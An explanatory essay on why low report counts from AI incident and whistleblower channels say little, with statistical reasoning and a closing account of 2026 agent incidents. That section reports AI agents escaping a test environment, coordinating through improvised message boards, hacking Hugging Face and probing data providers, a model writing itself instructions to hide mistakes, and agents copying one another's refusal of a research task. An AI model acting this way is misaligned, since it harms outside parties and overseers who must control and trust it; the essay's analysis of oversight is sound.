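# Interpreting low report volumes in AI incident and whistleblower channels

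## The channels and the steps from an event to a counted report

AI incident and whistleblower channels are set up so that people can report that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, or that the company behind it has broken the law or its own safety commitments. AI companies run some and governments run others. Most are new. California's reporting law for developers of the most capable models took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's AI regulator gained the power to enforce the EU's reporting requirement that August.

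If a channel shows two reports for a whole year, there may have been only two incidents, both reported. The same count could also come from forty incidents if thirty-eight were never counted, because nobody noticed them, nobody realised they were the kind of event the channel wanted, the people who knew kept quiet, or the form went to an inbox that nobody reads.

A reportable event is one that meets the channel's own definition of what people should report. The event rate is how often such events happen, whether or not anyone reports them, and the reporting probability is the chance that a reportable event leads to a report. That probability is 100% in the happy version of the example and 5% in the unhappy version, where the thirty-eight missing reports are the under-reporting. The published figure, the report volume, depends on both the event rate and the reporting probability, so a reader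 can't work out either one from it alone.

Channels also differ in what they count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident broadly, to include near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as well as events that caused harm. It notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Several of the channels below use much narrower definitions.

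### Internal whistleblower lines

An internal whistleblower line lets a company's staff report wrongdoing or danger to the company. Typically an employee writes to the legal or compliance department or calls a hotline, often with the option to remain anonymous. Outsiders see almost nothing of what happens next. Companies rarely publish how many reports they receive, and most AI companies were slow to publish even the rules for their lines.

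OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found in its AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had by then made a narrower commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, provided for staff to report possible breaches of that policy anonymously to a designated officer.

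Without the policy that shows what the line covers, the number of reports it receives would be hard to interpret. A general ethics hotline also takes complaints about harassment and expense claims, so it can receive many reports without any being about safety, while a line only for breaches of one safety policy will receive few even when it works well.

California has since made such lines a legal requirement. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists whistleblower channels and non-retaliation policies among the core requirements of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The labour-law part of the act requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting process, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors should therefore know the report volume, but the act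 does not require developers to publish it. The act also does not protect everyone who might use the line, because late amendments narrowed its protections, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

### Vendor incident portals

A vendor incident portal is a form or address through which users and outside researchers report faults in a company's AI product. Usually anyone who uses the product can report, there is no deadline, and the company decides what to publish, if anything.

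One company may run several channels that accept different kinds of reports, such as a feedback button under each answer, a form for abusive content, and a bug bounty, which pays researchers who find security flaws. When Google opened a separate bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and other problems with what a model writes, and asked people to report those through the feedback button instead. A low number of reports to that programme would therefore give no information about jailbreaks.

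Companies disclose only part of how they handle the reports they receive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes formal incident response plans with escalation thresholds, named response leads and on-call rotations. The entry for Google DeepMind on serious incident reporting frameworks reads "No information found", though the institute found a passage on notifying governments in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI announced another internal framework, meant to speed up incident reporting (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026), after outsiders had revealed some of its incidents.

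### California: SB 53

Government channels are the best documented of the three kinds. Many belong to a regulatory reporting regime, which legally requires companies to report defined incidents to an authority. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Legislators meant it to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to manage risks and disclose what they find, and gives public bodies the means to check.

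The reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among them the materialisation of a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. This is a high threshold, and disputes about it concern what counts as reportable.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, applies the reporting duty to any "frontier developer" and reserves other duties for large developers, although the law firm's summary limits the reporting duty to large developers too. Developers may also choose to report incidents involving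 less capable models.

Under the 24-hour rule, the urgent disclosure goes to whatever authority is appropriate, which may be a police force or a public safety agency. The 15-day duty to report to Cal OES is "subject to" that rule, and the wording leaves it unclear whether Cal OES must receive a report as well. The most serious incidents might therefore reach only an office that does not keep the count.

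Members of the public can also report, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a single secure portal for them and for developers. The statute requires a report to include the date, a short plain description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. A user who has only seen a chatbot do something alarming would find it hard to give those reasons, which a company's lawyers could easily supply.

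Large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Because these summaries cover risk assessments, they don't belong in an incident count.

Incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from covered employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. The Attorney General or Cal OES may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) noted that these recipients may receive redacted versions.

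The public gets an annual summary instead. From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must produce a report each year with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. This will probably be the first official figure from an AI incident regime in the United States, so its exact scope matters, and CounselStack's text shows several ways in which it could come out smaller than the number of reports sent in:

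- The summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public. A report from a user that nobody opens would not enter the summary.
- Cal OES must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.
- Cal OES may designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's, and a developer can then choose to comply with that rule instead. The federal rule need not require any report to California. If a large developer took this route, its incidents could vanish from the state's figures without any change in its conduct.

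Cal OES is also not expressly required to state how many reports it received. "Aggregated information" will presumably include a total, but Cal OES could satisfy that wording without one.

### New York and Illinois

Two more states have followed. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey groups together the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

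New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, not when it first notices something odd.

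Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, so until then an empty column for either state shows only that its law has not started. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to a July 2026 statement by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who reviews a company's logs could supply a second source, meaning a record of the same kind of events gathered independently of the channel.

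### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. One concerns the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay". The Act does not turn that phrase into a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies sign voluntarily, does so for its signatories:

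| What the incident involves | Time limit for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for the first report starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

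These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). The AI Office therefore no longer depends entirely on what companies volunteer. A low count from the first year comes from a period when providers risked little by not reporting.

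Under the Act's other duty, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Mätzler's list of the August 2026 measures, taken from the Commission's announcement, includes enforcement of the general-purpose duties, the transparency rules and enforcement of the prohibitions, but not the high-risk duties. Anyone comparing European figures across years will need to know which of the two duties each figure falls under.

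The AI Office launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. According to the European Commission, they can report in any EU language, attach documents, and then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox, all without giving a name. There is no deadline for reporting. A separate complaint tool handles alleged infringements of the Act, so a total from one tool would omit whatever arrived through the other.

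Much of the world has no reporting regime that could produce even a low count. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Which channels have published a count

As of early December 2026, none of these channels appears to have published the number of reports it received. Cal OES gives no figure on its portal page, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. The Commission's page for the whistleblower tool gives none either, a year after the tool launched. There also seems to be no public figure for the internal lines at AI companies.

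Bug bounties come closest, but their published figures cover only security findings that were accepted and paid. Google said in October 2025 that researchers had earned more than $430,000 over two years for flaws in its AI products. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounty, has displayed a running number of rewarded vulnerabilities. Neither figure includes reports that the companies rejected or never answered.

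Totals are not available, but it is known how a few individual incidents were handled. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same incident therefore adds one to the European count but may not appear in California's, even though nobody concealed it.

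Euractiv identified two more incidents that OpenAI had not formally reported to the AI Office. In one, its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers who revealed it in September, agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May 2026. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so the missing reports do not establish a breach. Of the three OpenAI incidents that the press could name, one had produced a formal report. Three cases are far too few to estimate a reporting probability, and journalists tend to pursue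 cases that went unreported.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. So far, the public has learned more from these second sources than from any official count.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) similarly recommends expanding incident reporting. It refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations are not yet law. If the Hugging Face break-in fell below the present reporting threshold, many of those incidents probably did too, and the first annual summary could show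 a count near zero even though the state considers the year alarming.

### From event to count

An incident must pass through six steps before it is counted in a published summary, and incidents lost at any step lower the count.

1. An event happens: an AI system, or the people who build and run it, cause harm or come close to it.
2. Someone notices, which for an AI agent working unattended may mean that a person reads the right log weeks later.
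3. The event fits the channel's definition, and the person who noticed it recognises that it does.
4. That person, or the company's legal team, decides to report, after weighing what reporting could cost and whether it would change anything.
5. The channel takes the report in and someone acts on it, so that it does not sit unread or go to an office that keeps no tally.
6. The organisation that runs the channel publishes a count, with enough detail on what it included for a reader to know what the number measures.

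## What a count of zero or near zero can prove

The number of reports a channel should expect in a given period is a product:

expected reports = event rate × exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is how much opportunity there was for reportable events to happen. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For an internal whistleblower line, the natural unit is the staff-year, which is one person employed for one year. For a vendor incident portal, it might be the number of deployments, and for a regulatory reporting regime, the number of months the reporting duty applied. The event rate has to use the same unit. Suppose a company has 2 reportable events per 1,000 staff-years, employs 500 people and keeps its line open for two years. Its exposure is 1,000 staff-years, so it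 should have about two events. If each event has a 50% chance of leading to a report, the company should expect one report.

Exposure should include only periods old enough for reports to have arrived. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that AI incident reports can lag days to months behind the event, and adjusts recent counts upwards to allow for this. A count of zero for last month may only reflect this delay.

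The reporting probability is also a product, with one factor for each of the four steps from noticing an event to getting a report into the channel. If 80% of events pass each step, 41% get reported. One weak step can limit the total. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training or test runs behind two of the cases the paper reported. Where such a monitor is the only way anyone would notice an event, the reporting probability can't exceed 20%, however willing staff are to report.

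The actual count will differ from the expected one by chance. Statisticians usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With m expected reports, the probability of exactly k is m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718, so the probability of none is e^(−m). If the events follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same independent probability of leading to a report, the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, with a smaller average.

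### Why a safe company and a silenced one look alike

Take three invented companies, each observed for a year:

| Company | Reportable events | Reporting probability | Expected reports | Chance of no reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silenced | 20 | 5% | 1 | 37% |
| Safe | 2 | 50% | 1 | 37% |
| Troubled but open | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.005% |

A count of zero almost rules out the troubled but open company, which would have a year with no reports about once in 22,000 years. Two reports would also be very surprising there, since the chance of two or fewer is only 0.3%. But the silenced company and the safe one have the same chance of producing any given number of reports, so nobody could use the count to tell them apart.

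Suppose an outsider initially considers the three companies equally likely. After a year with no reports, the probability of the silenced company and that of the safe company each rise from one in three to almost exactly one in two. A spokesperson who cites the zero as evidence of safety and a critic who cites it as evidence of silencing are both right.

Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data determine the product of the number of events and the probability of reporting, but not either quantity by itself. In *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out that, without further assumptions, the data always fit a reporting probability of 100%, which would mean that the reported events are all that occurred. A low count alone therefore can't rule out this most favorable interpretation.

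More years of the same data don't separate the event rate from the reporting probability. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) simulated larger and larger sets of reports using known values for both. Their estimate of the product of the two became steadily more precise, but their separate estimates stopped improving at a certain point, and the remaining uncertainty depended on their initial assumptions.

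US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to campus authorities each year. For their real data, Bradshaw and Blei used 11,369 of these yearly records, from 1,973 institutions between 2014 and 2019. The number was zero in 42% of the records, and 22% of the institutions had no reports in any year for which they had data. Some of the zeros came from schools with as many as 36,000 students. The model gave an overall rate of 2.6 to 2.8 assaults per 1,000 people a year, with roughly a fifth of them reported. At those rates, a school of 36,000 would have almost 19 reports a year on average, or somewhat fewer because the estimated rate per head falls as schools get bigger. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a zero at a school that size. Its assault rate, its reporting rate or both must differ from the average, but the zero doesn't show which.

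### Everyday concerns and catastrophes

The companies above had at least two reportable events a year. A channel for catastrophes might cover 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a working channel would receive a report of 90% of such events and a broken one 10%. The chance of a year without reports is then 84% if the channel works and 98% if it is broken. A silent year is likely in both cases, and it multiplies the odds that the channel is broken by 1.17 (98% divided by 84%).

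If nothing else changes, the factors for successive years multiply. Most people would accept a factor of 20 as fairly strong evidence, but reaching it takes about 19 years without a report. AI companies change their staff, products and procedures far too quickly to assume constant rates for that long.

A channel for everyday concerns might have 20 reportable events a year and the same two reporting probabilities. The working channel should then receive 18 reports a year and the broken one 2. After about ten weeks, silence is 20 times as likely from the broken channel as from the working one. After a full year the factor is almost nine million, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally, because by then a mistake in the assumptions is a much more likely explanation for the silence than luck.

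Both results follow from one rule. Silence is 20 times as likely from a broken channel as from a working one once the working channel should have produced three more reports than the broken one. A channel for everyday concerns reaches that point within weeks, so its silence is informative, but silence about catastrophes is nearly uninformative because a channel for them may never get that far. California's count of critical safety incidents will be close to the catastrophe case as long as the state keeps its present narrow definition.

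The same mathematics applies to safety tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how well a clean result on 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful output distinguishes a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate. When the higher rate is 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm, but when it is 0.01%, a single harm provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. A LessWrong post, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, makes the general point that as the expected evidence becomes less probable, the change in belief justified by its absence approaches zero.

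A single report can therefore outweigh many years without one. In the catastrophe channel, one report in a year favours the working channel by a factor of 7.7, and it would take almost 13 years without a report to cancel that out.

### The rule of three

A count of zero puts an upper limit on the rate of reports. If the expected number of reports were three, the chance of receiving none would be about 5%. So after zero reports, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the exposure (the "rule of three"). If 1,500 employees make no reports in two years, the exposure is 3,000 staff-years and the bound is one report per 1,000 staff-years. With one report, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3.

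Doctors use the rule of three for treatments that have not yet caused harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). An established contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, so the result is compatible with a reaction rate twelve times that of the old agent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, recommends looking at this upper bound instead of assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has happened yet.

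The doctors in the medical example would have seen any serious reaction, but a reporting channel only receives the events that people report, so the bound applies only to those. To bound all reportable events, we have to divide again by the probability that an event is reported. If that is 5%, the company with no reports could have had up to 20 events per 1,000 staff-years, or 60 over the two years. If nobody knows the probability, the rule puts no bound on the number of events. It also doesn't limit how severe they were, or what will happen once the company deploys a more capable model.

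### How prior beliefs decide the answer

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, for the question of whether a channel is broken, it is:

odds after the count = odds before × (chance of that count if broken ÷ chance of that count if working)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which was 1.17 for one silent year in the catastrophe channel. Someone who gave a 20% chance that the channel was broken should now give 23%, someone who started at 50% should move to 54%, and someone who started at 80% should move to 82%. The silent year barely reduces their disagreement. The ratio between the silenced company and the safe company is exactly 1 whatever the count, so the count should not change anyone's belief about which of the two it is.

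Starting from a neutral belief works badly when the count is zero, even if nobody hides anything. Winkler and colleagues compared several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, and found that after ten trials with no events the upper 95% bound ranged from just above zero to 24%, depending on the assumption. An informed starting belief works better. For the contrast agent, they assumed that the new product was probably about as risky as the old one and 95% likely to be less than five times as risky. This lowered the bound after 167 cases with no events from 1.8% to 0.11%.

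Neutral assumptions work even less well when events are under-reported. Bradshaw and Blei recount that Moreno and Girón showed in 1998 that some standard neutral assumptions about the event rate and the reporting probability lead to an infinite estimate of the number of events. Bradshaw and Blei therefore took their starting beliefs from a national crime survey that also asks people about crimes they didn't report. These beliefs help separate the event rate from the reporting probability, which the count alone can't do. In 2019, Randolph College had 4 reported assaults and the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had 5. The model estimated that 53% of assaults were reported at Randolph and 14% at Columbia, which implies about 8 assaults at Randolph and about 36 at Columbia.

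These estimates depend on the survey. Bradshaw and Blei found that if the survey misses more assaults than they assumed, the overall levels shift, but their conclusions about which kinds of school report less stay fairly stable. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which estimates tuberculosis cases in Brazil, similarly relies on an outside figure for the share of cases reported nationally. AI has no comparable survey of reportable events, so anyone who interprets a low count from an AI channel has to supply the prior and should state it.

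A deliberately pessimistic prior can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zeros when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. A cautious upper bound on the false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate implied 5.3%, so the cautious assumption understated her risk. Similarly, someone who assumes a high event rate to be cautious about safety will judge a silent channel too harshly, and may spend money fixing a channel that works.

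### Reports that cluster

All of this arithmetic treats events, and people's decisions to report them, as independent, but often they aren't. A single faulty release can lead to dozens of reports, and a manager's reaction to one complaint can stop a whole department from reporting.

Suppose a channel averages 10 reports a year. If the reports are independent, the chance of a year with none is 0.005%. If they instead come in bursts of five about the same fault, the channel averages only two bursts a year, and the chance rises to 14%. A count of zero would then no longer come close to ruling out the troubled but open company.

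AI incident records do cluster like this. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled largely from news coverage, held 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. A single entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users. The 12 full matches they found for 2025 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

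Part of the remedy is to count separate incidents instead of reports. The rule of three then gives a bound on the rate of reported incidents, though each incident may have harmed one person or thousands. A model can also let the rates vary between organisations and years. Bradshaw and Blei's model did this and predicted that 38% to 44% of the records set aside for testing would be zeros, and 42% were.

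Silence is harder to interpret when people stay quiet for a shared reason. An average reporting probability of 50% could mean that each person reports half of what they see. It could also mean that everyone reports everything in good years and nothing in bad ones, such as after a colleague loses their job for speaking up. With 20 events a year, the first kind of company would almost never have a silent year, while the second would have one in about half of all years. Successive silent years at the second company wouldn't be independent evidence, because the same fear could explain them all. This problem also undermines the 19-year calculation for catastrophes.

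The objection is right about the numbers, but it mostly makes a zero less informative than the simple model suggests, so it doesn't support reading a zero as good news. A more sophisticated analysis of the same series can't easily solve this problem. Some statisticians have tried to estimate reporting probabilities from how counts rise and fall over time, but *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) showed that the estimates depend on assuming the right pattern for the hidden events.

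### Information that separates the two factors

Separating the event rate from the reporting probability requires information about only one of them. The most direct kind is a second record of events. If an audit of a company's logs finds 20 reportable events in a year when the channel received one report, the reporting probability was about 5%. If the audit missed some events, the true probability is lower, and capture–recapture methods can use the overlap between the two records to estimate how many events appear in neither.

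Inspectors also miss violations, and the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation to account for this. The method fits two equations together, one for how often people break the rules and one for how much of the rule-breaking inspectors find. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied it to more than a thousand inspections of commercial reactors, and *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) presented it in general form.

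*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) estimated how much evasion US tax audits missed by comparing examiners. Some examiners found much more evasion than others, even after allowing for differences between the tax returns they handled. If two examiners look at similar returns and one finds twice as much, the other must be missing at least half. Feinstein estimated that the average examiner detected about 50% of the evasion. The resulting estimate of unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion from the tax authority's own method, which relied partly on a second round of audits with better information.

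That agreement is encouraging, but Feinstein warned that comparisons between examiners estimate relative detection rates much better than absolute ones. The simplest version of the model can estimate only the product of evasion and detection, as with reports. The absolute rates depended on how much evasion the best examiners detected, and estimates of that ranged from about 75% to over 90% across versions of the model. Feinstein suggested settling the matter by giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases. An AI company could similarly have several reviewers search the same sample of logs, with one given far more time than the others.

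Test reports avoid the problem of an unknown event rate, because the sender knows how many were sent. Suppose a working channel would acknowledge a test report 90% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time. One unanswered report then favours "broken" by a factor of 9, as much as almost 14 silent years in the catastrophe channel. But a test report only checks what happens after somebody has decided to report, so it can't show whether staff are too frightened to use the channel.

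A change in reporting rules can put an upper limit on how likely people were to report before it. If a company starts accepting anonymous reports and the count rises from 10 a year to 40 with no change in the underlying events, the old reporting probability can't have been much above 25%, whatever the event rate, because the new one can't be above 100%. This only works if the change affected reporting alone, so a company that launched a new model in the same month would learn little. The comparison is also unreliable when counts are small, since a rise from one report to four could easily be luck. In simulations with 50 observations, Brennan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the factor that drove reporting raised or lowered it.

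Repeated reports of one incident can also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' complaints to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. The first complaint establishes that the problem exists, and the number of further complaints before an inspector arrives shows how readily people there report. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. If known incidents at an AI company attract three independent reports on average, few incidents probably attract none. A channel with no reports has no duplicates to analyse, but reports from related teams may still be useful. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) used the fact that floods in New York tend to affect adjacent areas, so a district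 with no reports is probably flooded if the districts around it are. Similarly, if a team reports nothing but five teams using the same AI agents have had incidents, there is reason to suspect that it has had incidents too.

Finally, one can compare minor events with severe ones, as polio surveillance does. Polio can cause acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, but so can other illnesses that still occur where polio has disappeared. Our World in Data's *Rate of acute flaccid paralysis from non-polio causes* (2024) says a country should detect at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, or two where polio is endemic. A country with 10 million children under 15 should find at least 100 such cases a year. If it does, and finds no polio, that is good evidence that polio is absent, but if it finds only five, the lack of polio cases means little.

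An AI channel that receives many minor reports and no severe ones provides better evidence that severe incidents are absent than a channel that receives nothing, but the evidence is weaker than it is for polio. Doctors report the paralysis before anyone knows the cause, so polio and non-polio cases go through the same steps. An engineer usually knows whether an incident is minor or severe before deciding whether to report it, and a company's lawyers may treat the two very differently. The closest equivalent would be a category that staff must report before anyone has assessed the damage, such as every action an AI agent takes outside its permitted environment. *Deviant Machines* similarly calls for reporting regimes to count the cases that developers contained as well as the failures.

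## Whether the event is noticed and counts as reportable

A channel can receive a report of an event only if somebody notices the event and recognises it as reportable. The AI agent incidents of 2026 are a good test of both conditions because outside investigators later pieced together much of what the companies had seen and when. The largest of these incidents began inside OpenAI in May and ended in July with the break-in at Hugging Face.

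### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

*Deviant Machines* gives a dated account. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal software repository, asking for a missing file. Other agents began exchanging messages there, and from 26 May agents were reaching the open internet. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour "as early as late May" and raised it, but the company did not respond adequately. On 4 July the activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the messages, but by 8 July agents working on a test of hacking ability had started a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main break-in lasted from 10 to 12 July.

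Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI recognised it. Its security software connected the early signals but failed to mark the alert as critical or wake the on-call team. The company still detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (July 2026). On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day.

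OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own 69 days after the first note, and four days after the victim, Hugging Face, had made the intrusion public. California's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. If Hugging Face had also missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have discovered it much later or not at all, and the deadline would not have started until it did. It is unclear whether what the team saw in late May would have counted as discovery.

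No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate in hindsight, about the case it now knows best. The estimate also doesn't address the warning in late May, when people had already seen something wrong. A better monitor would have produced another alert, but someone would still have had to act on it.

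Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI gave access to. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff gave other details at a security conference in Las Vegas in August, including how the models had collaborated through message boards. Outsiders have therefore not independently examined May, when OpenAI had its best chance to stop the incident, even though this is the best-documented AI incident of the year.

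### Incidents that companies found late or outsiders found first

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had reached real systems during hacking exercises. A later review found a fourth that the first scan of the transcripts had missed. The first scan therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents, since the later review could have missed some too. Each incident lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

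*Deviant Machines* describes other delays. A monitor took six weeks to catch an OpenAI model that was writing instructions to itself to conceal mistakes. At Anthropic, one agent declined part of a research task, and other agents that shared its notebook then did the same. The performance figures looked normal, and staff noticed only after three days. Both companies noticed late despite having full access to the records, and anyone relying on them to report the events would have learned of them even later.

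Outsiders sometimes found incidents that no company had disclosed. Researchers at Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, studied the public records of a website that scans web addresses for threats. *Deviant Machines* summarises their findings (Cable and colleagues, 2026). On three occasions between 25 May and 21 June, agents with ordinary data-gathering tasks probed public data providers for security weaknesses after their normal requests failed. None of the attempts succeeded. The researchers linked two of the three to the OpenAI agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, which is good circumstantial evidence but not proof.

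They also found the same pattern as early as 6 March, and possibly in November 2025. Before this finding, the earliest known activity was in May. A table of incidents drawn from company disclosures would have shown none for March, and a reader could easily have taken that as a sign that agents did not yet behave this way.

Something similar happened after agents took over a German website in May. Reuters linked the takeover to OpenAI in early September, nearly four months later. OpenAI then confirmed what it called the "wiki incident" and promised the framework for faster disclosure mentioned earlier, but the public had already heard about the incident from journalists.

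In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers among those that had disclosed no such incidents, but warned that this didn't mean none had happened. Within days, Meta disclosed one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (August 2026). We can't infer much about the other companies from one case, but Meta's earlier silence was clearly weak evidence that it had had no incidents.

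Finding an incident also depends on how hard someone looks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined 122 evaluation runs in late July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the 8% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Still, it is one of the rare incident counts for which the total number of runs is known. If a developer ran a thousand tests under similar conditions and reported no such actions, the most likely explanation would be that it had not checked the transcripts carefully.

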